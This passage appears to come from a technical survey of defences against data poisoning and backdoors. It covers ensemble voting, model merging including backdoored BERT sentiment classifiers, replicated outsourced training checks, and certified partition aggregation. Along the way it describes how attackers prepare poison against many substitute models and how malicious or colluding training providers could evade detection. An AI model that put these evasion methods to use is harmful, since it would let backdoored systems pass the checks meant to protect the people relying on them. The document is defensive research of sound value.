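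Some published figures exaggerate the dependence between models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But forecasters who each give an event a sensible 30% chance are all off by 70 points if it happens, without sharing any misconception. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that the combined votes of five models are worth 1.6 independent evaluations, because the votes cluster much more than five random ones would. But correct votes also cluster, so five perfect models would score 1.0 by this method.

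Shared errors still limit the accuracy of voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. (The comparison is a little unfair to the vote, since the best model is known only after the answers are marked.) In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), even when all the models on a panel agreed, they were right on only 76.9% of questions in GPQA, the science test mentioned earlier, and 70.2% in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. In the unanimous GPQA errors that the researchers examined, all the models had applied the same convention or rule of thumb. On mathematics problems, where wrong answers can vary more, a three-quarters majority was right 98.5% of the time.

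None of these studies used poisoned models, and their correlations are of little use for judging the effect of a shared backdoor. Two models can have quite different weaknesses on ordinary questions and still respond to the same trigger, as the forest and the linear models did. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) distinguishes models that fail together everywhere from models that fail together on one vulnerable group of cases. Models with a shared backdoor would be an extreme example of the second kind, and an average over ordinary test questions would not reveal them because those questions don't contain the trigger.

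Whether the companies trained on the same documents matters more for poisoning. Much of their text comes from the public web, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia. That text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open training collection, or about 1,700 times the share that 250 documents had in the largest model's training data. Companies filter their text differently, and a backdoor that survives one company's later training may not survive another's, so some models in a mixed ensemble could be clean. But customers seldom know what the models they combine were trained on, so they can't count on a clean majority.

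## Targeted poisoning that succeeds in some training runs and fails in others

Targeted poisoning, which aims at one particular input and uses no trigger, can succeed with one random seed and fail with another, whereas a simple backdoor succeeds in nearly every training run. A vote among models trained on the same data is therefore more likely to prevent targeted poisoning than to prevent a simple backdoor.

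### One target, hundreds of training runs

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, were the first to make targeted poisoning with correct labels work on neural networks that the victim trains from scratch. In a typical test, they altered 500 dog pictures in CIFAR-10, or 1% of the training set, too slightly for a person to notice. They wanted a network trained on this set to label one chosen picture of a bird as a dog. They counted an attempt as successful only if the network labelled the bird a dog, not if it made some other mistake.

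They prepared six such sets of dog pictures for the same bird and trained 300 networks on each. With every set, about half of the networks classified the bird as a dog, so the outcome for this bird depended on chance in the victim's training, not on which set was used.

The attack succeeds more often when the training data contains more altered pictures. Huang and colleagues also trained 72 networks with no altered pictures, 72 with 250 and 72 with 2,500. None of the networks in the first group classified the bird as a dog, only some in the second did, and nearly all in the third did.

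In another test, they compared two ways of preparing the poison over 100 training runs. The simpler one succeeded in 51% of runs and the more thorough one in 60%. If the attack has the same independent chance of success in every run, and the runs where it fails give the correct class, the vote calculation used earlier can be applied to an ensemble of 11. The ensemble would return the attacker's answer 53% of the time with the simpler method and 75% with the more thorough one. For an attack that works in 30% of runs, the figure would be only 8%.

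*Witches' Brew* (2020), which introduced a stronger attack, tested one poisoned data set on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models for its customers, by training five models on it. The attacker's class was the top prediction in one run and among the top five in the other four. A vote among the five models would almost certainly have rejected that class.

### What an average success rate leaves out

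Most papers report one success rate averaged over many targets, but the vote calculation needs a separate rate for each target. Suppose an attack on 100 pictures has an average success rate of 60%. If each picture is misclassified in 60% of training runs, a majority vote of 11 classifiers raises the attacker's success rate to 75%. If instead 60 of the pictures are misclassified in every run and the other 40 in none, the classifiers agree on every picture and the vote leaves the rate at 60%. Similarly, voting could cut an average rate of 30% to 8% or leave it unchanged.

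Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested six attacks under common conditions. When they trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacks' average success rates ranged from 0.67% to 26%. Each trial used a new target and a newly trained network, so these figures mix differences between targets with differences between runs. A majority vote of 11 networks might therefore cut the strongest attack's success rate to about 4%, if success varies only between runs, or leave it at 26%, if success varies only between targets.

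The benchmark was meant to show how much published success rates depended on the test conditions. Two attacks worked 92% and 88% of the time in conditions close to their original tests, but only 51% and 19% of the time when Schwarzschild and colleagues used a common training algorithm and routine image alterations. Just flipping the target picture left to right reduced the first attack's success to 7%. These drops come from changes that a defender could make to a single model, and they don't show how ten retrained copies would differ.

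*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that plants a backdoor without showing the trigger in any training picture. Its success rate is a different measure from the others, the share of pictures with the trigger that a poisoned network assigns to the attacker's class. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the average was 85% when attacker and victim both used ResNet-18, and 57% when the attacker prepared the poison with VGG11, an older and weaker network design.

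A rate of 57% therefore doesn't mean that the backdoor worked in 57% of training runs. Souri and colleagues note that it worked on almost all triggered pictures in some cases and on few in others, and that success depends heavily on which two classes the attacker picks. They don't report whether retrained networks misclassify the same pictures. If the networks do, voting among them would not lower the rate.

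### How much depends on the target

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, come closest to answering this. They took 100 pictures of planes from CIFAR-10 and tried to have each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes, using the attack from *Witches' Brew* with 1% of the training set poisoned. They trained eight networks for each of these 900 attacks. The average success rate was 79%, made up as follows:

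| Successful runs out of eight | Share of the 900 attacks |
|---|---|
| All eight | 58.7% |
| Four to seven | 23.9% |
| Three or fewer | 17.4% |

An attack that succeeds in all eight runs almost certainly works in more than half of all possible runs, since an attack that worked exactly half the time would succeed eight times in a row only 0.4% of the time. Nearly all attacks in the first group would therefore still succeed against a vote among many models, while most in the third would fail. For the overall average to be 79%, the middle group must have succeeded in between 57% and 85% of its runs, so the attacker would probably win most of those votes too. A vote would therefore do about as badly against this attack as a single model.

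Mostly, attacks on some targets always succeed and attacks on others rarely do, though about a quarter of the attacks fall in between. Huang and colleagues had already found that success varied widely among 20 pictures of planes and depended more on the particular picture than on the pair of classes.

Some of the difference is predictable before any attack. Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often they classified each test picture correctly throughout training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time for the 50 planes with the most stable correct predictions and 94% of the time for the 50 least stable. A network's confidence at the end of training didn't reveal this. But stability is only a rough guide. Its correlation with the success of the same attack was −0.14 among 200 randomly chosen planes, and it didn't consistently predict success on TinyImageNet, a collection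 with 200 classes.

Disagreement among an ensemble's members can fail to warn of poisoning. Clean networks disagree most about the unstable pictures, so an ensemble would normally flag them. But poison also works most reliably on those pictures, and once it has worked on every member, they all predict the attacker's label.

The success of weaker attacks depends more on chance. For four tests with eight runs per target, the table compares the reported spread in success rates across targets with two extremes. If all targets are equally vulnerable, their measured rates still differ a little, because eight runs give only a rough estimate. If each target is misclassified either always or never, the spread is as large as it can be. The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points, and those for *Witches' Brew* are calculated from its standard errors.

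| Test | Average success | Spread if all targets are equally vulnerable | Reported spread | Spread if targets always or never fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' attack, rerun in *Witches' Brew* | 42.5% | 17 | 26 | 49 |
| *Witches' Brew*, poison not prepared for the victim's image alterations | 32.5% | 17 | 39 | 47 |
| Xu and colleagues, stable dog pictures, 0.1% of data poisoned | 26.3% | 16 | 22 | 44 |
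| Xu and colleagues, unstable dog pictures, 0.1% of data poisoned | 66.2% | 17 | 39 | 47 |

Most of the variation comes from the training runs in the first and third tests, and from the targets in the other two. Each test in *Witches' Brew* used only ten targets, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that neither pattern holds for all attacks.

The stable dog pictures are the best case for voting. If they were all equally vulnerable, an ensemble of 11 classifiers would cut the attacker's success rate from 26% to about 4%. They differ somewhat, so a more realistic estimate is about 13%, which is still half the original rate. These figures apply to an attacker who can alter only 50 of the 50,000 training pictures. With 500 altered pictures, attacks on stable dogs succeeded 96% of the time, so voting would help little.

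### Preparing poison for many models

An attacker doesn't know which random seed the victim will use. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes this uncertainty about retraining as a major obstacle for attackers. Attackers usually respond by preparing the poison against several substitute models with different starting weights, so that it works on most of them and is more likely to work on the victim's model too. This preparation also works against an ensemble's vote, because the ensemble's members are more models of the same kind.

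The next table gives the gains measured on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned. All success rates are for single victim models.

| Attack and victim | Prepared against one model | Prepared against several |
|---|---|---|
| *Witches' Brew*, ResNet-18 | 45% | 55% (four models) |
| *Witches' Brew*, VGG11 | 8% | 35% (six models of three designs) |
| *Witches' Brew*, average of three designs | 29.7% | 40.7% (six models of three designs) |
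| Souri and colleagues, basic version, ResNet-18 | 63.5% | 74.8% (four models) |
| Souri and colleagues, full version, ResNet-18 | 85.3% | 88.5% (four models) |

Huang and colleagues depended even more on preparing poison against several substitute models. Poison prepared against one model hardly worked on newly trained networks, and success rose with the number of substitutes up to around 24, then levelled off. Preparing 500 pictures against that many substitutes took about six hours on a graphics processor, so computing time is no great barrier.

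A majority vote can magnify a gain of ten percentage points in an attack's success rate. If every target were equally vulnerable, an attack that works in 45% of runs would win a majority vote of 11 models 37% of the time, and one that works in 55% of runs would win 63% of the time. The same preparation would then raise the attacker's success rate by 26 points instead of ten. If the preparation instead makes the attack succeed in every run against a few more targets, the gain against an ensemble stays at about ten points.

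He et al. designed poison to keep working when the trained network differs somewhat from the one the attacker used. This raised the success rate of the *Witches' Brew* attack from 73% to 80% on CIFAR-10 and, with fainter alterations, from 62% to 87% on CIFAR-100. The method succeeded about as often as preparing the poison against many models, with much less computation.

A defender can make the members differ in more than their seeds. When He and colleagues prepared the standard attack with ResNet-18, it worked on 73% of ResNet-18 victims but only 43% of VGG11 victims and 36% of vision transformers, which have a quite different design and had been pretrained in this test. In a mixed ensemble, the unaffected members might therefore outvote the poisoned ones. Mix-Up, a training method that blends pairs of pictures, reduced the attack's success rate on ResNet-18 to 58%, still enough to win most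 votes if targets are equally vulnerable.

The attacker can also prepare the poison on other designs. In the *Witches' Brew* test above, adding VGG11 to the substitutes raised success on VGG11 from 8% to 35%. In tests on VGG11 by Souri and colleagues, the poison worked on 32% of triggered pictures when prepared on ResNet-18 alone, and on 85% when prepared on six substitutes that included VGG11, even without a step that normally strengthens the attack. A mixed ensemble protects better if the attacker doesn't know or can't guess which designs it contains.

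Some pictures remain hard to attack even with more poison. For ten of the most stable pictures in CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues increased the poison from 1% of the training set to 5%, and the success rate stayed between 64% and 78%. An attacker who needs one particular picture misclassified may find that it is a stable one, while an attacker who can choose among many pictures will look for an unstable one.

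### Abstaining, and the missing test

An ensemble that can abstain defends better against attacks that work only some of the time. When choosing between two classes, the selective ensemble of ten described earlier predicts only if at least nine members agree. If an attack works in 60% of runs, that ensemble returns the attacker's class about 5% of the time, compared with 75% for an ordinary vote of 11. It usually abstains.

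The protection weakens quickly as the attack becomes more reliable. When the attack succeeds in 80% of runs, the selective ensemble returns the attacker's class 38% of the time, and this rises to 91% when the attack succeeds in 95% of runs. More than half of the 900 attacks on planes succeeded in all eight runs, so many of them would probably pass this test undetected.

To protect vulnerable pictures, Xu and colleagues recommend manual inspection, certified defences and checking for disagreement within an ensemble, but they don't test the last of these. None of the other papers discussed here tests a vote among models trained on the same poisoned data as a defence against targeted poisoning, and a literature search found no such test elsewhere.

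Huang and colleagues count the labels from 60 poisoned networks and call them votes, with "dog" receiving the majority. But the attacks used ten different birds, with six networks for each, so the count is an average success rate, not an ensemble's decision about one picture.

A direct test would need little extra work. Researchers who have already trained eight networks for every target could take a vote among the eight and report the result beside the average for single models. They could also report how many targets got the same wrong answer from all eight networks, which would show how often abstention fails.

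## One poisoned model among clean ones: the same training job at several cloud providers

Poisoned data reaches every member of an ensemble, but if the data is clean and an attacker tampers with only one member, the others still work properly. Counting votes then shows how much harm the poisoned member can do.

### How far one member can move a vote

Suppose seven clean mail filters would vote five to two that a message is phishing, a margin of three. An attacker takes over one of the five and makes it vote "legitimate". The vote is now four to three, and the margin has dropped by two. One member can't lower the margin by more than two, since it has only one vote. With m poisoned members, the margin drops by at most 2m, so they can't change a result whose margin is larger than 2m. If the margin is exactly 2m, they can force a tie.

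A single poisoned member can reverse a four-to-three vote, but only if it is one of the four, because the other three would have voted "legitimate" anyway.

The bound also applies in reverse, from the observed vote to the clean one. This is more useful in practice because the owner only sees the votes after any tampering. If at most one of seven members is poisoned and the observed vote is five to two, the same class would have won if that member had been clean. If the observed vote is four to three, a poisoned member could have changed the winner. Certificates for poisoned training examples use the same count.

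The table shows how one poisoned filter affects a vote among seven filters choosing between two classes, assuming the poisoned filter is always wrong and the six clean filters make independent errors.

| Chance that a clean filter is right on this message | Vote wrong, seven clean filters | Vote wrong, six clean and one poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| 0.55 | 39% | 56% |

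A company using only the poisoned filter would get the wrong answer every time, so the vote helps a great deal on the first two kinds of message. It helps much less on the third, where the clean filters often split three to three and the poisoned one decides the result. An attacker who writes the messages can exploit this by adding the trigger to a borderline message.

### Averages and unbounded scores

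Suppose there are two classes, and two clean members give the correct class a score of 0.6 while a poisoned member gives it 0. The correct class wins a majority vote by two to one, but its average score is 0.4, so averaging picks the wrong class.

In an ensemble of n members, one member can change the gap between two classes' average scores by at most 2/n, by switching its scores from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1. This is the voting bound divided by n. However, a clean member with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 casts a full vote for the correct class but adds only 0.2 to the total gap in scores. When scores are averaged, one poisoned member with scores of 0 and 1 therefore cancels five such members.

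Averaging can also pick the correct class when voting doesn't. If four clean members give the correct class 0.95, 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45 and a poisoned fifth gives it 0, the correct class loses the vote three to two, but its average is 0.56. So averaging is safer when the clean members that are right are very confident, and voting is safer when they are only narrowly right.

*Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) analyses the trimmed mean, a common repair that drops the highest and lowest scores for each class before averaging. It proves that the share of inputs on which corrupted members can change the result is at most the share on which the clean members' average scores for the top two classes are too close together. The gap needed depends on how much the members' scores vary. With 17 members, four of them corrupted, the formula requires a gap of about 5.6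 times the scores' standard deviation, so if the standard deviation is 0.1, the leading class has to be ahead by 0.56. With one corrupted member, a gap of about 1.8 standard deviations is enough.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10, four corrupted members out of 17 reduced the accuracy of plain averaging to 24.6% under the most damaging of six attacks, in which the attacker knew how the server combined the scores. The trimmed mean did little better, at 27.2%. A small neural network they trained to combine scores under such attacks reached 48.2%. These results show how fragile averages can be, but we can't tell from them how much safer voting would have been, because the comparison doesn't include a majority vote and the members had learned from different data, which made them disagree more than members that differ only in their seed.

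Averaging is much more dangerous if the members output raw scores, called logits, that have not been converted to positive numbers adding up to one. A member that gives one class 0.98 and the other 0.02 has raw scores about 4 apart. A poisoned member can output raw scores 100 apart in the other direction and outweigh 24 such members. Dhasade and colleagues tested an earlier defence, COPUR, that works with raw scores. When they multiplied the corrupted scores by 16 instead of 1, or raised the number of corrupted members from one to four, COPUR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell almost to the level of random guessing. A system that averages scores should therefore convert them itself, or at least reject scores outside the permitted range.

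### Several poisoned members

Three poisoned members out of seven do little harm if each has its own trigger and a message contains only one of them. The other two poisoned members then behave like clean filters on that message, and the figures in the table above still apply. If all three respond to the same trigger with the same class, the attacker gets three votes, and all four remaining members must be right for the vote to be right. The vote is then wrong 19% of the time if a clean filter is right 95% of the time, and 59% of the time if it is right 80% of the time.

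Different triggers protect the ensemble only if the attackers don't cooperate. Someone who knows all three triggers can often put them in one message. Different target classes help more, because they split the poisoned votes among several wrong answers.

### Repeating part of a training job elsewhere

A company without its own computers for training has to trust a cloud provider to train its model as agreed. It could order the whole job from seven providers and let the seven models vote, but it would then pay for seven training runs and have to run seven models on every input. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheaper system, RTTD (Replicate Training To Detect), which repeats only parts of the job at other providers and compares the results.

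The client, the company that orders the training, supplies the data, the network design, the starting weights and the training settings. The provider can ignore all of this, add any amount of backdoored data or change the training program, and the client sees only the returned weights. Jia and colleagues assume that the client can reach n providers, that at least a known share r of them are honest, and that the malicious ones don't collude or use identical backdoors.

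The procedure has these steps:

1. The client divides the job into short stretches called sub-runs, each with k training steps. One provider, the primary, carries out all of them and returns the weights after each one.
2. For some sub-runs, the client also sends the same starting weights and instructions to the other n − 1 providers. The primary can't tell which sub-runs these are.
3. The client measures how differently each pair of returned models behaves.
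4. It sorts these distances and looks for the group that varies least, with as many distances as there should be pairs of honest providers.
5. It tests whether enough of the primary's distances to the other models could belong to this group. If they couldn't, it treats the primary as malicious.

The method depends on keeping chance differences between models small. In a sub-run, all providers start from the same weights and train only briefly, so the models from honest providers differ little. A provider that also teaches the network a backdoor produces a model that differs more from the others.

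Jia and colleagues measure the distances with a method called Zest. It takes a set of reference images, hides random segments of each, and records how the network classifies the altered versions. It then fits a linear model for each image, which shows how much each segment counts towards each class. The weights of all these linear models form the network's signature, and the distance between two networks is the cosine distance between their signatures.

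The main experiment had 16 providers, eight honest and eight malicious, which makes 120 pairs. In 28 of these pairs, both providers are honest, so the client looks for the 28 consecutive distances in the sorted list with the smallest variance. An honest primary should have seven distances that match this group, one for each of the other honest providers. The client compares these two sets of distances with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which gives the probability of a difference this large if both sets came from the same source. If that probability is below 1%, the primary fails.

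### What the experiments found

Each malicious provider used one of eight backdoors, ranging from a white square to changes that people can't see. Jia and colleagues repeated the experiment 15 times with different data sets and settings, and tested every provider as if it were the primary. RTTD classified 239 of the 240 providers correctly (99.6%). It caught all 120 malicious providers and wrongly flagged one honest one. This is a strong result, but the 120 malicious cases repeat the same eight attacks, so they are weaker evidence that RTTD would catch a different attack.

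For comparison, they tested Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector that examines one model on its own and searches for an unusually small pattern that makes the model assign images to one class. It missed about half the backdoored models when the attacker trained on the backdoored images at a hundredth of the normal learning rate (the step size for weight updates).

RTTD needed about six honest providers to exceed 95% accuracy, whatever the total number of providers. Six were enough among eight, and also among 22, where they made up only 27%. A malicious majority is harmless here because the malicious models differ from each other as well as from the honest ones, so their distances don't form a tight group.

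The number six comes largely from the statistical test. With three honest providers, the test compares two distances with three, and the probability it calculates can't fall below 20% even if the two sets don't overlap. The minimum is 2.4% with four honest providers and 0.2% with five. For small groups, Jia and colleagues replaced the test with an outlier rule, which made no errors with as few as five providers. They caution that they chose the rule's threshold to suit these results, so it may not work elsewhere.

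They also fine-tuned a language model to sort news articles, with three honest and two malicious providers, and correctly identified each provider as honest or malicious. Zest works only for classifiers, so comparing models that write text would require another measure of distance.

Detection is less reliable early in training, when the network changes quickly and clean models diverge. In the first sub-run, accuracy was only 74%. A learning rate ten times higher caused the same problem later in the run. Jia and colleagues argue that backdoors planted at the start tend to fade as training continues, and they confirmed this for one network on CIFAR-10. An attacker who wants the backdoor to last would then have to reinforce it later, when detection works better.

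### Cost and the sub-runs that nobody checks

With n providers, checking m sub-runs of k steps each takes m·k·(n − 1) extra training steps. Jia and colleagues give the example of a job with 45 sub-runs of 2,000 steps each. If the client uses eight providers and checks nine sub-runs, the other seven providers carry out 63 extra sub-runs in total, or 1.4 times the original job. Seven complete extra training runs would take five times as much compute. The client also ends up with one model instead of eight, so prediction takes no more compute than with a single provider.

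But the other 36 sub-runs go unchecked. If a malicious provider tampers with only one sub-run, there is a 20% chance that the client checks it. If it tampers with ten, the chance that at least one is checked rises to 92%. How many sub-runs an attacker needs to tamper with depends on how quickly the backdoor fades. The provider doesn't know how long the job will last, so it can't easily wait until the end to tamper. A client can make waiting pointless by always checking the last few sub-runs.

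Passing a check is not evidence that the starting weights were clean. In some of the tests, the network already contained a backdoor when the sub-run began, and RTTD cleared the honest providers that continued its training. This was correct because they had not added the backdoor, but the backdoor may still be in the model.

### Attackers who know the method

An attacker who knows about RTTD can try to keep the backdoored model close to a clean one. This is easy if the client measures distances between the models' weights, because training the backdoor with a very low learning rate hardly changes the weights. Jia and colleagues found that this attack could hide a malicious provider, so they compare the models' behaviour instead.

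They then attacked their own measure of behaviour. The simulated attacker trained a clean copy of the model as instructed, then trained the backdoored model to imitate the copy's answers on partly hidden images. This brought the two models closer, but they remained clearly further apart than two honest models. It made little difference whether the attacker knew the exact reference images or had to guess similar ones.

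The people who designed the defence also chose its tests, which cover two backdoors and one main strategy. The results show that the simplest evasion fails, but an attacker may find a better way to make a model that behaves like a clean one except on inputs containing the trigger.

### If the providers collude

When two of three providers are honest, there is only one distance between honest models, so there is no group of distances to find. Jia and colleagues suggest sending the same job to each provider five times and treating the results as if they came from 15 providers. In their test, RTTD still identified the malicious provider when it returned the same backdoored model all five times, which is equivalent to five colluding providers among 15.

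The method worked in this test because the distances between honest models varied least. They were not the largest group, since there were 45 of them and 50 distances between an honest and a malicious model. The five identical models had only ten distances among themselves, too few to make up the group of 45 that the client was looking for.

The client can mistake a larger group of colluders for the honest group. If eight of 16 providers return the same backdoored model, the 28 distances between their models are all zero, with no variance. The client takes these distances for those of the honest group, so it clears the colluders and accuses the honest providers. Jia and colleagues accept that RTTD may often fail once there are at least as many colluders as honest providers.

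The client's choice of r can make collusion even easier. Suppose ten of 16 providers are honest, but the client cautiously assumes only six. It then looks for a group of 15 distances, and six colluders can supply these with the 15 distances between their identical models. A low r lets the client tolerate many independent attackers, but it also lets a smaller group of colluders pass as the honest group. The client could reject exact duplicates, but the colluders could vary their models slightly.

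Whether the assumption of independence is reasonable depends on who the attacker is. Competing cloud companies have little reason to plant the same backdoor in a customer's model, but a tampered software library that they all use could insert it without their knowledge. RTTD also can't detect poison in the client's own data, because the honest providers' models would all contain the same backdoor and pass.

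Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, need only two providers. They search for a pattern that changes the models' outputs and makes their internal representations as different as possible. Two models can't produce a majority vote, so a further test is needed to identify the poisoned one. They briefly retrain both models on clean data, which weakens a real backdoor, and flag a model if the pattern's success rate drops by more than 20 percentage points. In tests with one network design and three attacks on each of two image collections, the method classified 97.5% to 100% of models correctly. It also worked on models that process both images and text, with somewhat more errors. Without the retraining step, it wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of clean models. They assume that the provider doesn't know how the client will test the model, so their results are less informative about a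 determined attacker than those of Jia and colleagues.

### Finding a faulty member from its votes

An owner who already runs an ensemble can look for a bad member by comparing the members' votes over many inputs. *Detecting Erroneous Classifiers in Batch Distributed Inference* (Shicht and Cassuto, 2025) studies this for two classes, with one member whose answers are randomly flipped at some rate before they are counted.

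Their simplest detector counts how often each member disagrees with the majority of the others and flags the one with the most disagreements. It needs no earlier records, but it always flags a member, even if every member is working properly.

Another detector uses known rates of agreement between pairs of members. If two members normally agree with probability p and one of them starts flipping a share ε of its answers, they agree with probability (1 − 2ε)p + ε. The owner can rearrange this to estimate the flipping rate:

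ε = (p − observed agreement) / (2p − 1)

If two members normally agree on 90% of inputs but now agree on 74%, the estimate is 0.16 / 0.8, or 20%. Averaged over all its partners, the faulty member's estimate is about ε, while each healthy member's is only ε/(n − 1), because only one of its partners is faulty. A more elaborate version calculates how unlikely the observed votes would be if a member were healthy, and flags that member only if the unlikelihood exceeds a chosen threshold.

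Shicht and Cassuto tested the simplest detector with four networks that distinguish even from odd digits. After each batch of 100 to 300 pictures, they excluded the network the detector flagged and took a vote among the rest. At high flipping rates, this method was almost as accurate as always excluding the faulty network. Without detection, accuracy fell steadily as the flipping rate rose.

Random flips are much easier to notice than a backdoor. Suppose each filter normally disagrees with the majority on 5% of 10,000 messages, or about 500, give or take 22. A backdoored filter that behaves normally except on ten messages with the trigger has about ten more disagreements, too few to stand out. Counting disagreements can find a broken or crudely sabotaged filter, but it would probably miss a backdoor that the attacker uses only occasionally. Methods that compare the models themselves can be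 applied before the attacker uses the trigger.

### Averaging the weights of clean and backdoored models

Merging the weights of models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network is another way to dilute the effect of a poisoned one. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, tried this with BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They made five backdoored versions, each with a different kind of trigger, such as rare words, an inserted sentence or an unusual sentence structure, and poisoned 20% of the training data for each.

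The table gives attack success rates in percent. The last column shows how often a clean model assigns the same altered reviews to the attacker's class because the changes alone cause it to misclassify them.

| Attack | Backdoored model alone | Merged with one clean model | Five backdoored models merged | Five backdoored and one clean merged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (rare words) | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
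| InsertSent (inserted sentence) | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Syntactic (sentence structure) | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| LWS (synonyms) | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| BITE (words typical of one class) | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

Merging each backdoored model with one clean model removed only part of its backdoor. Merging five backdoored models worked better, even with no clean model among them, because each contributed a fifth of the merged weights instead of half. This depends on the backdoors being different. If all five models had learned the same trigger, averaging would probably have kept it, just as a vote would. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93% in all these mergers.

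The clean models should also have been trained similarly. When Arora and colleagues added a clean model fine-tuned on another collection of film reviews, the rare-word attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. With three clean models fine-tuned on three other collections, its success rate fell to 13.1%.

*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about merging models for different tasks. Adding a clean model for the same task as the backdoored one only partly reduced the backdoor's effect, and a method designed to suppress backdoors during merging did better.

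Averaging weights, like averaging raw scores, does not limit one model's influence. A model whose weights moved further during training has more effect on the merged weights. This may explain why the defence was weaker when the backdoored model had trained for longer than the clean one. When the backdoored model had made nine passes through the data and the clean one three, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after merging. Attackers can also prepare for merging. *BadMerging* (2024) describes backdoor attacks designed for models that someone will later merge.

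## Giving each model different data: partitions, bagging and separate owners

If the members of an ensemble train on different data, a poisoned example affects only some of them, and the others vote as they would have without it. Poisoned data then does no more damage than a few poisoned members would, so the vote margin again limits what the attacker can do. However, each member trains on less data and so makes more mistakes.

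### One example, one member

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence of this kind that comes with a proof. Deep Partition Aggregation, or DPA, works as follows:

1. A hash function turns each training example into a whole number. For pictures, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
2. The remainder after dividing this number by k decides which of k parts the example belongs to.
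3. The developer trains one model on each part.
4. The k models vote. A tie goes to the class that comes first in a fixed order.

The hash value depends only on the example, so adding or removing one example never moves another to a different part. The random split that OWASP recommends can lack this property. For example, if a program shuffles the examples and cuts the list into equal parts, adding one example may move many others to different parts.

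An added example lands in one part and can corrupt only the member trained on it. Suppose a mail filter has 50 members, of which 30 vote "phishing", 12 vote "legitimate" and 8 vote "spam". The margin is 18, and each corrupted member lowers it by at most two. With eight corrupted members, "phishing" still wins by 22 to 20. A ninth can force a tie at 21. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂,

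certificate = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is one if a tie would go to the runner-up and zero otherwise. The prediction in the example therefore tolerates eight added or removed messages, or nine if the tie rule favours "phishing". This holds for any attack, including one by somebody who knows the hash function and aims each message at a particular member.

An altered message counts as two changes because altering it can change its hash value, so that one part loses a message and another gains one. A certificate of eight changes therefore covers only four altered messages.

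If the developer had trained all 50 members on the full data with different seeds, the same 30–12 vote would certify nothing, because a single added message would be in all 50 training sets. Such a message would rarely change ten votes, but a certificate has to cover the worst message an attacker could write, and the vote count alone can't show that this message would change fewer than ten.

The proof also requires training to be repeatable, so that a member whose part of the data is untouched is identical to the one the clean data would have produced. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples before training and fix every member's random seed, using a different seed for each part to make the members' errors less alike. Because of the rounding differences mentioned earlier, training in practice does not quite meet this requirement.

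The certificate extends to backdoors if the trigger does not fool an ensemble trained on clean data, an assumption that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) makes explicit. If the vote on a picture with a trigger has a certificate of eight, and the attacker made at most eight changes to the training data, then an ensemble trained on the clean data would have given the same answer for that picture.

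The 2026 paper *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* extends the method from separate items, such as pictures or messages, to networks of linked items, where changing one link can affect how a model treats many items. The paper assigns each link to a part by hashing the features of the two items it connects, so a poisoned link still reaches only one member.

### What smaller training sets cost

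Levine and Feizi tested DPA on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10, and German traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column of the table gives the largest number of added or removed training pictures for which at least half of the test pictures are correctly classified and certified.

| Data | Parts | Pictures per part | Accuracy, one member | Accuracy, vote | Changes tolerated on half the test pictures |
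|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy enough that a model can learn something useful from 20 pictures. When the training data is split into 3,000 parts, a typical model is wrong about half the time, but the wrong votes are spread over the nine other digits, so the correct digit usually gets the most votes.

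On CIFAR-10, splitting the data into 50 parts lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points compared with a good network trained on all 50,000 pictures, which is right about 90% of the time or more. Using 250 parts raises the largest possible certificate from 25 to 125, since a certificate can't exceed half the number of members. But the members become so inaccurate that the actual margins and certificates shrink.

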